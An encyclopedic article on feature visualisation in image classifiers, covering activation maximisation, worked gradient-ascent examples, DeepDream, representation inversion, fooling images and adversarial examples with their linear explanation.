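# Feature visualisation: generating inputs that show what neural networks detect

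## What feature visualisation is and where it began

Feature visualisation is a family of methods for studying what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. A researcher picks one part, such as the output for the class "bell pepper", and searches for an input, usually an image, that makes that part's value as high as possible. People then look at the image and judge what the part detects. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, but researchers have since applied the methods to language models, image generators and models of the brain's visual system. The search is called activation maximisation, and some authors use that term interchangeably with feature visualisation.

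### The parts of an image classifier

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It consists of layers of neurons, and each layer computes new numbers from the outputs of the layer before it. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights in small steps. For a classifier, this continues until the outputs fit the examples' labels.

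The classifiers in most of this work are convolutional. Their neurons are arranged in a grid that matches positions in the image, and the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. If a filter detects vertical edges, its channel contains one neuron for a vertical edge in the top left corner, another for one slightly further right, and so on across the image. A "unit" means any single part of the network whose activation someone studies, whether a neuron, a channel or an output, and a "feature" is a property of the input that a unit responds to.

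One convolutional network turns up again and again: GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, built for an annual image-recognition contest. It takes a colour image 224 pixels square and has 22 layers with weights. As the image passes through, the grid gets coarser and the channels more numerous. After the first layer there are 112 by 112 positions and 64 channels; about half-way, 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels; near the end, 7 by 7 positions and 1,024 channels. The half-way stage thus holds about 100,000 neurons but only 512 channels. The last layer puts out 1,000 scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

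$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

The classes come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014. The contest used a subset with 1,000 classes and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training images. Because 120 of the classes are dog breeds, a network trained on the subset has to learn many details of fur and muzzles. GoogLeNet did well for its time. When seven versions of the network voted together, their top five guesses missed the right class for 6.67% of the test images.

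Feature visualisation also depends on the gradient of an activation with respect to the input. For every pixel value in an image, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would change if that value rose slightly. For GoogLeNet that makes 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 positions in three colours), which software can compute in a single backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights on fixed examples, whereas feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The software moves every pixel a little in the direction of its gradient and repeats this many times, turning an image of random noise into one that strongly activates the chosen unit.

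### Attribution and dataset examples

Feature visualisation is easy to confuse with attribution, which starts from an existing image and measures how far each part of it was responsible for the network's response. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat the two as the main lines of work on making networks understandable, and they warn that older papers sometimes called attribution "feature visualisation".

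Attribution and feature visualisation use similar techniques. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced an attribution method and a way of generating images, both of which use the gradient of a class score. For attribution, they computed the gradient once for a given photograph and displayed its size at each pixel as a saliency map, which shows where small changes to that photograph would alter the score most. For generation, they used the gradient repeatedly to alter the image itself, producing an image that represents the class and isn't based on any particular photograph.

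A much simpler approach is to run a large collection of real images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These are called the unit's dataset examples. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), lists four problems with this approach. Researchers have to run the whole collection for each unit, the most informative image may not be in the collection, and a large set of pictures is hard to reduce to a description of the unit. The fourth problem, and the most serious, is that researchers cannot tell which part of an image caused the response. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, they cannot tell from the photograph whether it responded to the bird or the branch. More photographs will not help much if most birds in the collection sit on branches.

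The original reason for generating inputs was to separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely correlates with the cause. Real images usually contain both. A search that starts from noise and follows the gradient should add a detail, such as a branch, only if it raises the activation. Olah and colleagues make this argument and support it with a handful of neurons for which the generated images differ from the real ones.

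The separation is not perfect. In another of their examples, the image generated for one unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet contained eyes and downward-curving edges, as though the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images at once and also optimised them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. So a single generated image can also contain more than the unit needs, and here real photographs helped to correct the reading. Dataset examples also offer variety, since a collection can include images that activate a unit weakly or moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly.

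### From optimal stimuli to activation maximisation

Neuroscientists had encountered the bird-and-branch problem decades earlier. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and the light and dark spots they showed the animals produced no response. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that they had spent several hours on one cell when they slid a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell burst into activity. According to Scientific American, the cell was responding to the edge of the glass slide as it moved into place, not to the dot.

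The stimulus that makes a cell fire most is known in neuroscience as its optimal stimulus. In a review of methods for finding it, DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write the problem as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the firing rate that stimulus $x$ produces and $X$ is the set of stimuli that the experimenter permits. The choice of $X$ matters a great deal. Many sensory cells fire more whenever contrast goes up, so a search without limits would end by turning the contrast up as far as the equipment allows. A common remedy is to hold the total energy of the stimulus, the sum of its squared values, at a constant.

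Nobody has a formula for a living cell's response $f$, so its gradient can't be calculated. In early experiments on the visual system of frogs, researchers instead changed the stimulus at random and recorded which changes went with more firing. In a computer model of a cell, the formula is known. Berkes and Wiskott (2006) studied model cells whose response is a quadratic function of the input, and gave an algorithm for finding the stimuli of fixed energy that most excite or inhibit such a cell.

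Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, brought the idea to networks of several layers and gave it the name activation maximisation. Until then researchers mostly looked at the first layer, where a picture comes for free. A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x + b$, and among all images $x$ of a given size the one that maximises this sum is proportional to $w$ itself, so it is enough to display the weights. A neuron in the third layer has weights too, but they apply to the outputs of the second layer and do not form an image. Erhan and colleagues therefore posed the search as

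$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x).$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, measured before the final non-linear step, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, which stay fixed. The norm $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a constraint such as a fixed norm, the first-layer problem would have no solution, because doubling the image doubles the weighted sum. They set $\rho$ to the average norm of the images in the dataset and rescaled the image to that norm after every gradient step.

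They studied two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers, that learn from images without labels. In a deep belief net, each layer learns a probability model of the outputs of the layer below. In a stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer learns to restore its input after random corruption. One dataset contained 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, and the other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 pixels square. These inputs have only 784 and 144 numbers, compared with 150,528 for GoogLeNet.

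Erhan and colleagues ran the search for each unit from nine random starting images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. The activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels, so one would expect it to have many separate peaks and each search to end on a different one. Erhan and colleagues called the result surprising and left open whether they had been consistently lucky or whether these units really do have a single dominant peak. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units. The pattern generally activated its own unit strongly and the others much less, so the patterns were not just images that excite every unit.

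The patterns were also visually interpretable. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes resembling digits, and units trained on natural image patches produced gratings and corners. In one belief net, the first-layer weights looked so poor that the researchers might have dismissed the network, but its second-layer units produced the oriented edge patterns that good models of natural images usually learn.

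When they moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, different starting points no longer led to the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple. They doubted that a single simple picture could represent a unit trained on larger images, though they were still hopeful about convolutional networks.

Even when the search converges, a single optimal stimulus does not show how far the input can change before the unit stops responding, as Le, Ngiam and colleagues (2010) point out in *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*. They computed the curvature of the activation around the optimum and made videos that moved along the directions in which the activation fell least. In the videos for typical trained units, the optimal pattern shifted, rotated or changed in size. Some units with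 random, untrained weights also had optimal stimuli resembling gratings, so a viewer could have mistaken them for trained units from the still images alone, but their videos were jumbled.

### Class images from a convolutional classifier

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. Their network had five convolutional layers and three further layers, and it had learned from the contest's 1.2 million labelled images. The labels made one thing easier. In a network trained without them, somebody first has to work out which neuron, if any, stands for a given class; in a classifier each output already has its class. They looked for an image $I$ that solves

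$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the logit of class $c$. The second is a penalty that grows with the squared pixel values and replaces the fixed norm used by Erhan and colleagues. The larger the constant $\lambda$, the more the logit must rise to offset a given increase in the squared pixel values. The optimisation started from an image of zeros, and the average training image was added to the result.

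They maximised the logit rather than the probability because the softmax probability of "bell pepper" rises when its own logit rises, but also when the other 999 fall, which can happen without the image looking any more like a pepper. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less distinct. Maximising the logit produced pictures that they judged by eye to be understandable, with several aspects of a class's appearance in one frame. The paper includes no test of whether other people could name the classes.

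The formulation is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the problem as Erhan and colleagues did but leaves out the condition on the norm. *SALVE* (2025) keeps the squared penalty, adds one on differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies the search to features that a second network has extracted from the first. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimises images on models that predict human brain-scan responses.

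### The freest search gives the least readable images

All of these searches restrict the image in some way, if only by limiting its intensity, because an unrestricted search can produce images that people can't interpret. Nguyen and colleagues took a standard ImageNet classifier, started from a random image and followed the gradient of the "bell pepper" output without restricting the image. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained noise. The search met its objective, since the image activated the unit strongly, but a viewer could learn next to nothing from it about peppers or about the unit.

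Researchers have responded by adding requirements to the search, and Olah and colleagues arrange the results on a scale from least to most restricted. An unrestricted search relies least on outside assumptions, but its images are the hardest to read. The next methods penalise noise or require the image to keep its effect when shifted or rotated, and stronger ones use models of what real photographs look like. Each step tends to make the images more natural, but with the strongest models it can be unclear whether a detail came from the network under study or from the model of photographs. The scale ends with the dataset examples themselves, which are easy to read but may include things the network isn't detecting.

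## How an input is optimised to activate a unit

If $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit for a permitted input $x$, activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

Software uses gradient ascent to change an image in small steps that increase the unit's activation, because nobody can solve for the best image by algebra in a network with many layers.

### Gradient ascent step by step

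The search needs a starting image, and random noise is the usual choice. Erhan and colleagues drew the value of every pixel independently between 0 and 1. The software runs this image through the network (the forward pass) and reads off $a(x)$. A backward pass then gives the gradient, and the software moves the image a short distance along it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

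Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is the step size. The gradient describes the activation accurately only near the current image, so the software recomputes it after every step. The search is slow if $\epsilon$ is very small, and the image can jump past the peak if $\epsilon$ is large. Researchers choose $\epsilon$ by trial and error. Erhan and colleagues found that one value worked for all the units in a layer.

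When an update takes the image outside the permitted set, for instance by making it too bright, the software either rescales the whole image to a fixed norm or clips each pixel to a permitted range. The choice affects the result. When Erhan and colleagues kept the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1, the patterns got worse. They argued that the limit might be unnecessary, because they wanted to see what the unit filters for, which need not be a valid image of a digit.

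The loop ends when the activation has almost stopped rising, when it passes a chosen threshold, or after a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* uses 1,000 steps throughout. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps with Adam, a version of gradient ascent that adapts the step size separately for each variable. None of these rules guarantees that the search has reached a peak. According to *Feature Visualization*, plain gradient methods seem to keep improving the image as the number of steps grows exponentially, so a published image might have improved further with more steps.

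### Two units small enough to solve by hand

Take an image with only two pixels, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and a unit that computes the weighted sum $a(x) = w \cdot x$ with $w = (3, 4)$. Permit only images of length 1, so that $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The length of $w$ is 5, and the product $w \cdot x$ equals $5\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the weights. It is highest when the two point the same way:

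$$x^* = \left(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{4}{5}\right) = (0.6, 0.8), \qquad a(x^*) = 3(0.6) + 4(0.8) = 5.$$

As for any first-layer neuron, the optimal image is the filter itself, here scaled to length 1.

Gradient ascent reaches the same answer. Suppose it starts at $(1, 0)$, where the activation is 3. The gradient is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, because each weight is the rate at which the activation rises with its pixel. With a step size of 0.1, the first update gives $(1.3, 0.4)$. Rescaling that to length 1 gives about $(0.96, 0.29)$, which raises the activation to 4.04. Two more steps raise it to 4.56 and 4.80, and it then approaches 5 in smaller and smaller increments.

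The best image for the same unit changes with the limit. If each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1 and the length doesn't matter, the best image is $(1, 1)$, with an activation of 7. Both pixels are equally bright, so a viewer can no longer tell that one weight is larger than the other. The squared penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used does preserve the proportions of the weights, because the maximum of $w \cdot x - \lambda\|x\|^2$ is at $x = w/2\lambda$. For $\lambda = 2.5$, this is again $(0.6, 0.8)$.

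A unit in a later layer can respond to more than one pattern. Let

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. One term is positive when the left pixel is brighter and the other when the right pixel is brighter, so the sum is simply the size of the difference, $|x_1 - x_2|$. Among images of length 1 it has two maxima, at about $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Both give an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

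The starting image determines which maximum the search finds. Wherever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, the gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a search from $(1, 0)$ brightens the left pixel relative to the right one and ends at $(0.71, -0.71)$. A search from $(0, 1)$ ends at $(-0.71, 0.71)$. If the two pixels start out exactly equal, both terms are zero, at the corner of the ReLU, where software commonly sets the gradient to zero, so the search never moves. This happens when the search starts from an image of zeros, but almost never when it starts from a random image.

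Someone who ran the search once could conclude that this unit detects only a bright pixel to the left of a dark one, and miss that it also detects the reverse. Erhan and colleagues proposed three ways of handling a unit with several maxima: average the results, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all. For the two-pixel unit, the average is $(0, 0)$, a blank image to which the unit doesn't respond. The two activations are equal, so neither result can be chosen as the highest, and only displaying both images describes the unit correctly.

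Nobody knows in advance how many maxima a unit in a real network has, and repeated searches may not find them all. Nguyen and colleagues note that searches from different random images often end in similar pictures, even though a single unit in a higher layer can respond to quite different things. One face unit, for example, responded to both human and lion faces. As one remedy, they describe sorting the training photographs into groups and starting a search from the average image of each group.

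### Neurons, channels and classes

So far $a(x)$ has been the activation of one unit, but the same algorithm can maximise any differentiable quantity computed from the network. Researchers call this quantity the objective, and images made from the same network for different objectives have to be interpreted differently.

If the objective is the activation of one neuron in a convolutional layer, only part of the image can change. For example, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, takes images 227 pixels square, but a neuron in its third convolutional layer receives input from a patch of only 99 by 99 pixels. Outside that patch, the gradient is zero, so the starting noise doesn't change. The usual alternative is to maximise the sum of the activations across a whole channel, as *Feature Visualization* does for most of its images. All the neurons in a channel share a filter, so the sum increases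 wherever another copy of the pattern can fit. Repeated eyes in a channel image are therefore not evidence that the unit needs more than one eye to activate.

The channel objective also applies to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* treats one entry in that list as a channel and combines its values across all the patches. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) instead identifies the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction, then searches for the image with the largest sum of their activations.

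For a whole class there are two candidates, the logit $S_c$ and the probability $P_c$. A small example bears out Simonyan and colleagues' reason for preferring the logit. Suppose that a classifier has only two classes and both logits are 2, so that each class has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first logit to 4 increases the probability of its class to 0.88, but so does lowering the second logit to 0. With many classes, the gradient of the probability is

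$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right).$$

The sum over $k$ pushes the image away from features that support the currently probable classes. When the target class is "bell pepper", for example, an update can raise the objective just by removing features that suggest cucumber.

*Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but suggests a different explanation, that the softmax may just be hard to optimise through. The formula suggests how this could happen. In a network with 1,000 classes, a noise image may give the target class a probability of about 0.001, and the factor $P_c$ then shrinks the gradient about a thousandfold. Near a probability of 1, the expression in brackets approaches zero, and progress stalls again. If this were the only problem, an equivalent objective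 that is easier to optimise should fix it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried one, based on the logarithm of the sum in the softmax, and it seemed no better than the raw probability. This is evidence against their explanation, at least in its simplest form, though they did not settle the question.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image which maximises one unit's logit may activate other units in the same layer even more strongly. Maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", because the animals look alike. The image then shows what the antelopes have in common and may leave out what is unique to the hartebeest. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the softmax or its logarithm when the aim is to find what distinguishes a unit from its neighbours. Maximising the probability tends to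 produce poor images, but according to *Feature Visualization*, a strong learned model of real photographs corrects this. Without such a model, the logit remains the common choice, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* still defends it for the reasons Simonyan and colleagues gave.

A researcher can also reverse the sign and search for the input that makes the activation as low as possible. For the weighted sum above, that input is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, the filter with light and dark exchanged, and the activation is −5. This works only if the software reads the value before the ReLU. After the ReLU, every image with a negative sum has an activation of exactly zero, so there is no gradient to follow. For the unit that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, the lowest value is zero, which occurs whenever the two pixels are equal. The negative image therefore shows that this unit does not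 activate when brightness is uniform, which neither of the positive images shows on its own.

### DeepDream: amplifying what a layer already detects

In all of these searches, someone chooses beforehand which unit or class to maximise. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, described a method in which a photograph determines what is maximised. They fed the photograph to the network, picked a layer and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected in it. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), Google soon released the code under the name DeepDream, and a small art movement grew out of it.

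The objective is the sum of the squares of all the activations in the layer, and its gradient explains the effect:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \sum_i a_i(x)^2 = 2 \sum_i a_i(x) \, \frac{\partial a_i(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The update weights each unit's gradient by the unit's current activation. A unit with an activation of 3 has three times the weight of a unit with an activation of 1, and a unit at zero has none. After the update, the strongly active units are usually even more active, so their weight grows. Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate this feedback with a cloud that looks faintly like a bird. Each pass makes the cloud more bird-like and strengthens the network's response to birds, until a detailed bird appears.

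A DeepDream picture depends on the chosen layer, the network's training data and the starting photograph. Early layers, which respond to edges and their orientations, produced strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers produced parts of animals or whole objects. A network trained mostly on pictures of animals turned clouds into animals, including hybrids such as a "Pig-Snail". Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. Because the picture reflects the contents of the photograph as well as what the layer can detect, it is a poor guide to any single unit.

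Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, called a related method caricaturization. They recorded the layer's positive activations for the original photograph once and used them as fixed weights throughout the search, whereas in DeepDream the weights change with the image. Caricaturization exaggerates the combination of features in the original photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi also mentioned that some people use "deep dream" for activation maximisation in general, which blurs the difference between amplifying a photograph and searching for the input that most activates one unit.

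*Inceptionism* also contains ordinary class images, which Mordvintsev and colleagues generated from noise while constraining neighbouring pixels to be similar. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but they did not report checking the training photographs.

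Optimisation separates causes of the network's response from mere correlates, but a cause of the response need not be part of the object. An arm is not part of a dumbbell, yet it apparently raised this network's score for "dumbbell", so the search added it. If a network has learned to respond to something that only accompanies an object, that thing will appear in the class image, which can expose a fault in what the network has learned.

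### Inversion: what a layer keeps and discards

A high activation says little about everything else in the layer. Inversion takes the whole layer into account. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of all the activations in a layer for the image $x$, known as the image's code. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took the code $\Phi_0$ of a real photograph and searched for an image with the same code:

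$$x^* = \arg\min_x \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} + R(x).$$

The fraction measures the mismatch between the codes, and $R$ is a regulariser that favours natural-looking images. The search starts from noise and moves against the gradient, because the aim is now to minimise the objective. The search uses only the photograph's code, so anything that reappears in the result came from the code or from $R$.

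The two-pixel unit $|x_1 - x_2|$ illustrates how inversion reveals what a layer discards. For the image $(1, 0)$, its activation is 1. Inversion may return $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(3, 2)$, since all three produce the same activation. The unit keeps the size of the difference between the pixels but loses their overall brightness and which one is brighter. Comparing several reconstructions from the same code shows such losses in a real layer.

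Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the method to every stage of a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs it had not been trained on. They expressed the mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs. It rarely exceeded 20%, and it averaged 8.5% for the 1,000 logits. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were faithful to the photograph but became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the later layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole image, contained parts similar to those in the photograph but arranged differently. When the photograph showed a flamingo, reconstructions from near the end of the network contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Reconstructions of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the 1,000 classes still showed recognisable traces of it at every depth.

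Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, found that the last layers of AlexNet keep some information about position. For each layer, they trained a separate network to predict the photograph from the code. The training minimised the squared error in the pixels, so the best possible prediction is the average of all the natural images that share the code, and any detail the code doesn't determine comes out blurred. Their reconstructions from the last layers were blurry but had the right colours and roughly the right positions, both of which were missing from the sharper pictures that Mahendran and Vedaldi had obtained for the same layers.

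A trained inverter can also fill in details that are missing from the code. When Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale pictures, their networks often coloured sky and grass correctly, although the descriptions contained no colour. To test whether AlexNet's code contained colour, they changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. The inverter recovered the colour of each version from the logits. It could not have produced a blue apple from what it had learned about apples in general, so the colour information must have been in the code.

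Setting the five largest logits to zero did little harm to the reconstruction, so most of the information about the picture lay in small differences among the logits of unlikely classes. In the first of the three later layers, replacing every non-zero activation with the same constant hardly changed the result, so the pattern of active and inactive neurons held nearly all the information. These findings may explain why the two methods disagree. A search that leaves a mismatch of several per cent can miss small differences in the code, which may record colour and position. A layer may therefore still hold a feature that is missing from an optimised reconstruction.

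Matching a photograph's code more closely does not make the reconstructed image more like the photograph. For the logits, Mahendran and Vedaldi cut the average mismatch from 8.5% to 5.3% by weakening one of their regularisers a hundredfold. But when they weakened it considerably, the reconstructions hardly resembled natural images, even though they still matched the codes very accurately.

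## What optimisation without constraints produces

Activation maximisation without restrictions on the image produces unnatural results, as inversion with a weak regulariser does. One example is the fine-grained noise that a classifier labelled a bell pepper. According to *Feature Visualization*, careful tuning of the step size doesn't prevent this. If the optimisation runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in real photographs tends to appear, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image.

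The difficulty persists in recent work. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) tried activation maximisation on medical image classifiers and concluded that the simple form of the method is not enough to give visual insight into them. Accuracy could rise while the generated images became harder to interpret.

The high activation is genuine, though. That leaves the question of why a network that classifies photographs well should respond so strongly to noise.

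### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had hoped to generate recognisable images. They used trained versions of two classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet. The LeNet version misclassified 0.94% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. For each image, they recorded the classifier's confidence, which is the softmax probability of its predicted class.

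Most of the images in "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for every class. It picks one of these at random, alters it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the altered image gets a higher probability for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image.

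They encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, an image is a list of pixel values that mutate independently, so an image that starts as noise can easily stay noise. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and evolution alters this network. Because one change affects many pixels, the pictures tend to have symmetries and repeated motifs. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used the same encoding to breed pictures of recognisable objects by selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's label for such a picture was often related to the breeder's. The indirect encoding could therefore produce images that both people and networks recognise.

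For digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like handwriting. For ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. The indirect encoding reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs, but a person who didn't know the intended class would still not have guessed it from the image.

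Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent to generate images, starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added and raising the softmax probability of a class until it reached 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognisable. Regularisation made them more recognisable but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

A viewer who is told the class of a regular image can often find something in it that belongs to that class, such as orange on blue for a starfish, red stitching on white for a baseball, or a grid of buttons for a remote control. An image needs only the features that separate its class from the other 999, not the rest of the object. Many images also repeated one motif. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence often fell a little. They took this as a sign that the networks learn parts and textures more than the overall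 structure of an object.

Some of the images also got the same label from networks that were not used to make them. An average of 64.4% of the images evolved on one AlexNet got the same label from another that differed only in its random starting weights, though both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. Agreement was lower between different architectures, with AlexNet and GoogLeNet giving the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet. Two unrelated labellings with 1,000 classes would agree about 0.1% of the time, so these images contain something that several networks have learned, but also much that is specific to one.

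### Adversarial examples

A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had started from photographs that a network classified correctly. They looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign a different class of their choosing:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, written as $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $r$ is the change, $f$ gives the class that the network assigns, and $l$ is the chosen class. Finding an exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so the researchers used a gradient-based search that balances the size of $r$ against the network's error on class $l$. The search succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples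 was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and was hardly visible.

Szegedy and colleagues called these images adversarial examples. Like fooling images, they are made by following a network's gradient with respect to the pixels. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the starting image as the main difference between the two. A search that starts from random pixels tends to produce a fooling image, while one that starts from a real photograph may change the network's classification before the picture visibly changes.

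Random changes of the same size do very little. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. The effect depends on the direction of the change, and a random change is almost never in a direction that causes errors.

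Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but unevenly. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 neurons caused an error rate of 20.3% in a similar network with layers of 100 neurons. Examples made for the smaller network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger one. Random noise with greater distortion caused no errors in either network.

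The figures for LeNet and AlexNet come from old and mostly small networks, and may not carry over to the largest vision models in use today. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates that adversarial weakness is still a current subject for convolutional networks in general, but weakness to small changes in a photograph does not measure what an unconstrained search produces.

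### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images that are hard to find by chance. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause that applies even to a single weighted sum.

Let a unit compute $a(x) = w \cdot x$, and suppose that each of the $n$ pixel values may change by at most $\epsilon$. The most effective change raises every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. No term then cancels another, and the activation rises by

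$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the total gain grows with the number of pixels.

For an image of GoogLeNet's input size, $n$ is 150,528. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, and let every input move by one brightness step, 1/255. If all the changes go in the helpful direction, the unit gains

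$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical size of the total then grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015.$$

The two changes look equally faint to a viewer, but one has 388 times the effect of the other.

If the unit is a logit and the other logits stay fixed, a gain of 5.9 multiplies the odds of the class by $e^{5.9}$, or about 365. This raises a probability of 0.1% to about 27%. Moving every input by two brightness steps instead of one raises the same 0.1% to about 99%. The random change multiplies the odds by only about 1.015.

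Designers favour components such as ReLUs because they make training easier, and deep networks built from ReLUs consist of many linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a method designed for linear models to work on deep ones too. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the network's error once and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. For GoogLeNet, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the label of a photograph. On MNIST, a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one deep network misread 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

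They also tracked the logits of a digit classifier as $\epsilon$ increased. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. The linear explanation predicts both results, which count against the idea that adversarial examples occur in small scattered pockets. The linear explanation also helps to explain transfer, since networks that learn similar weights from similar data will share many of the directions in which changing the input causes errors.

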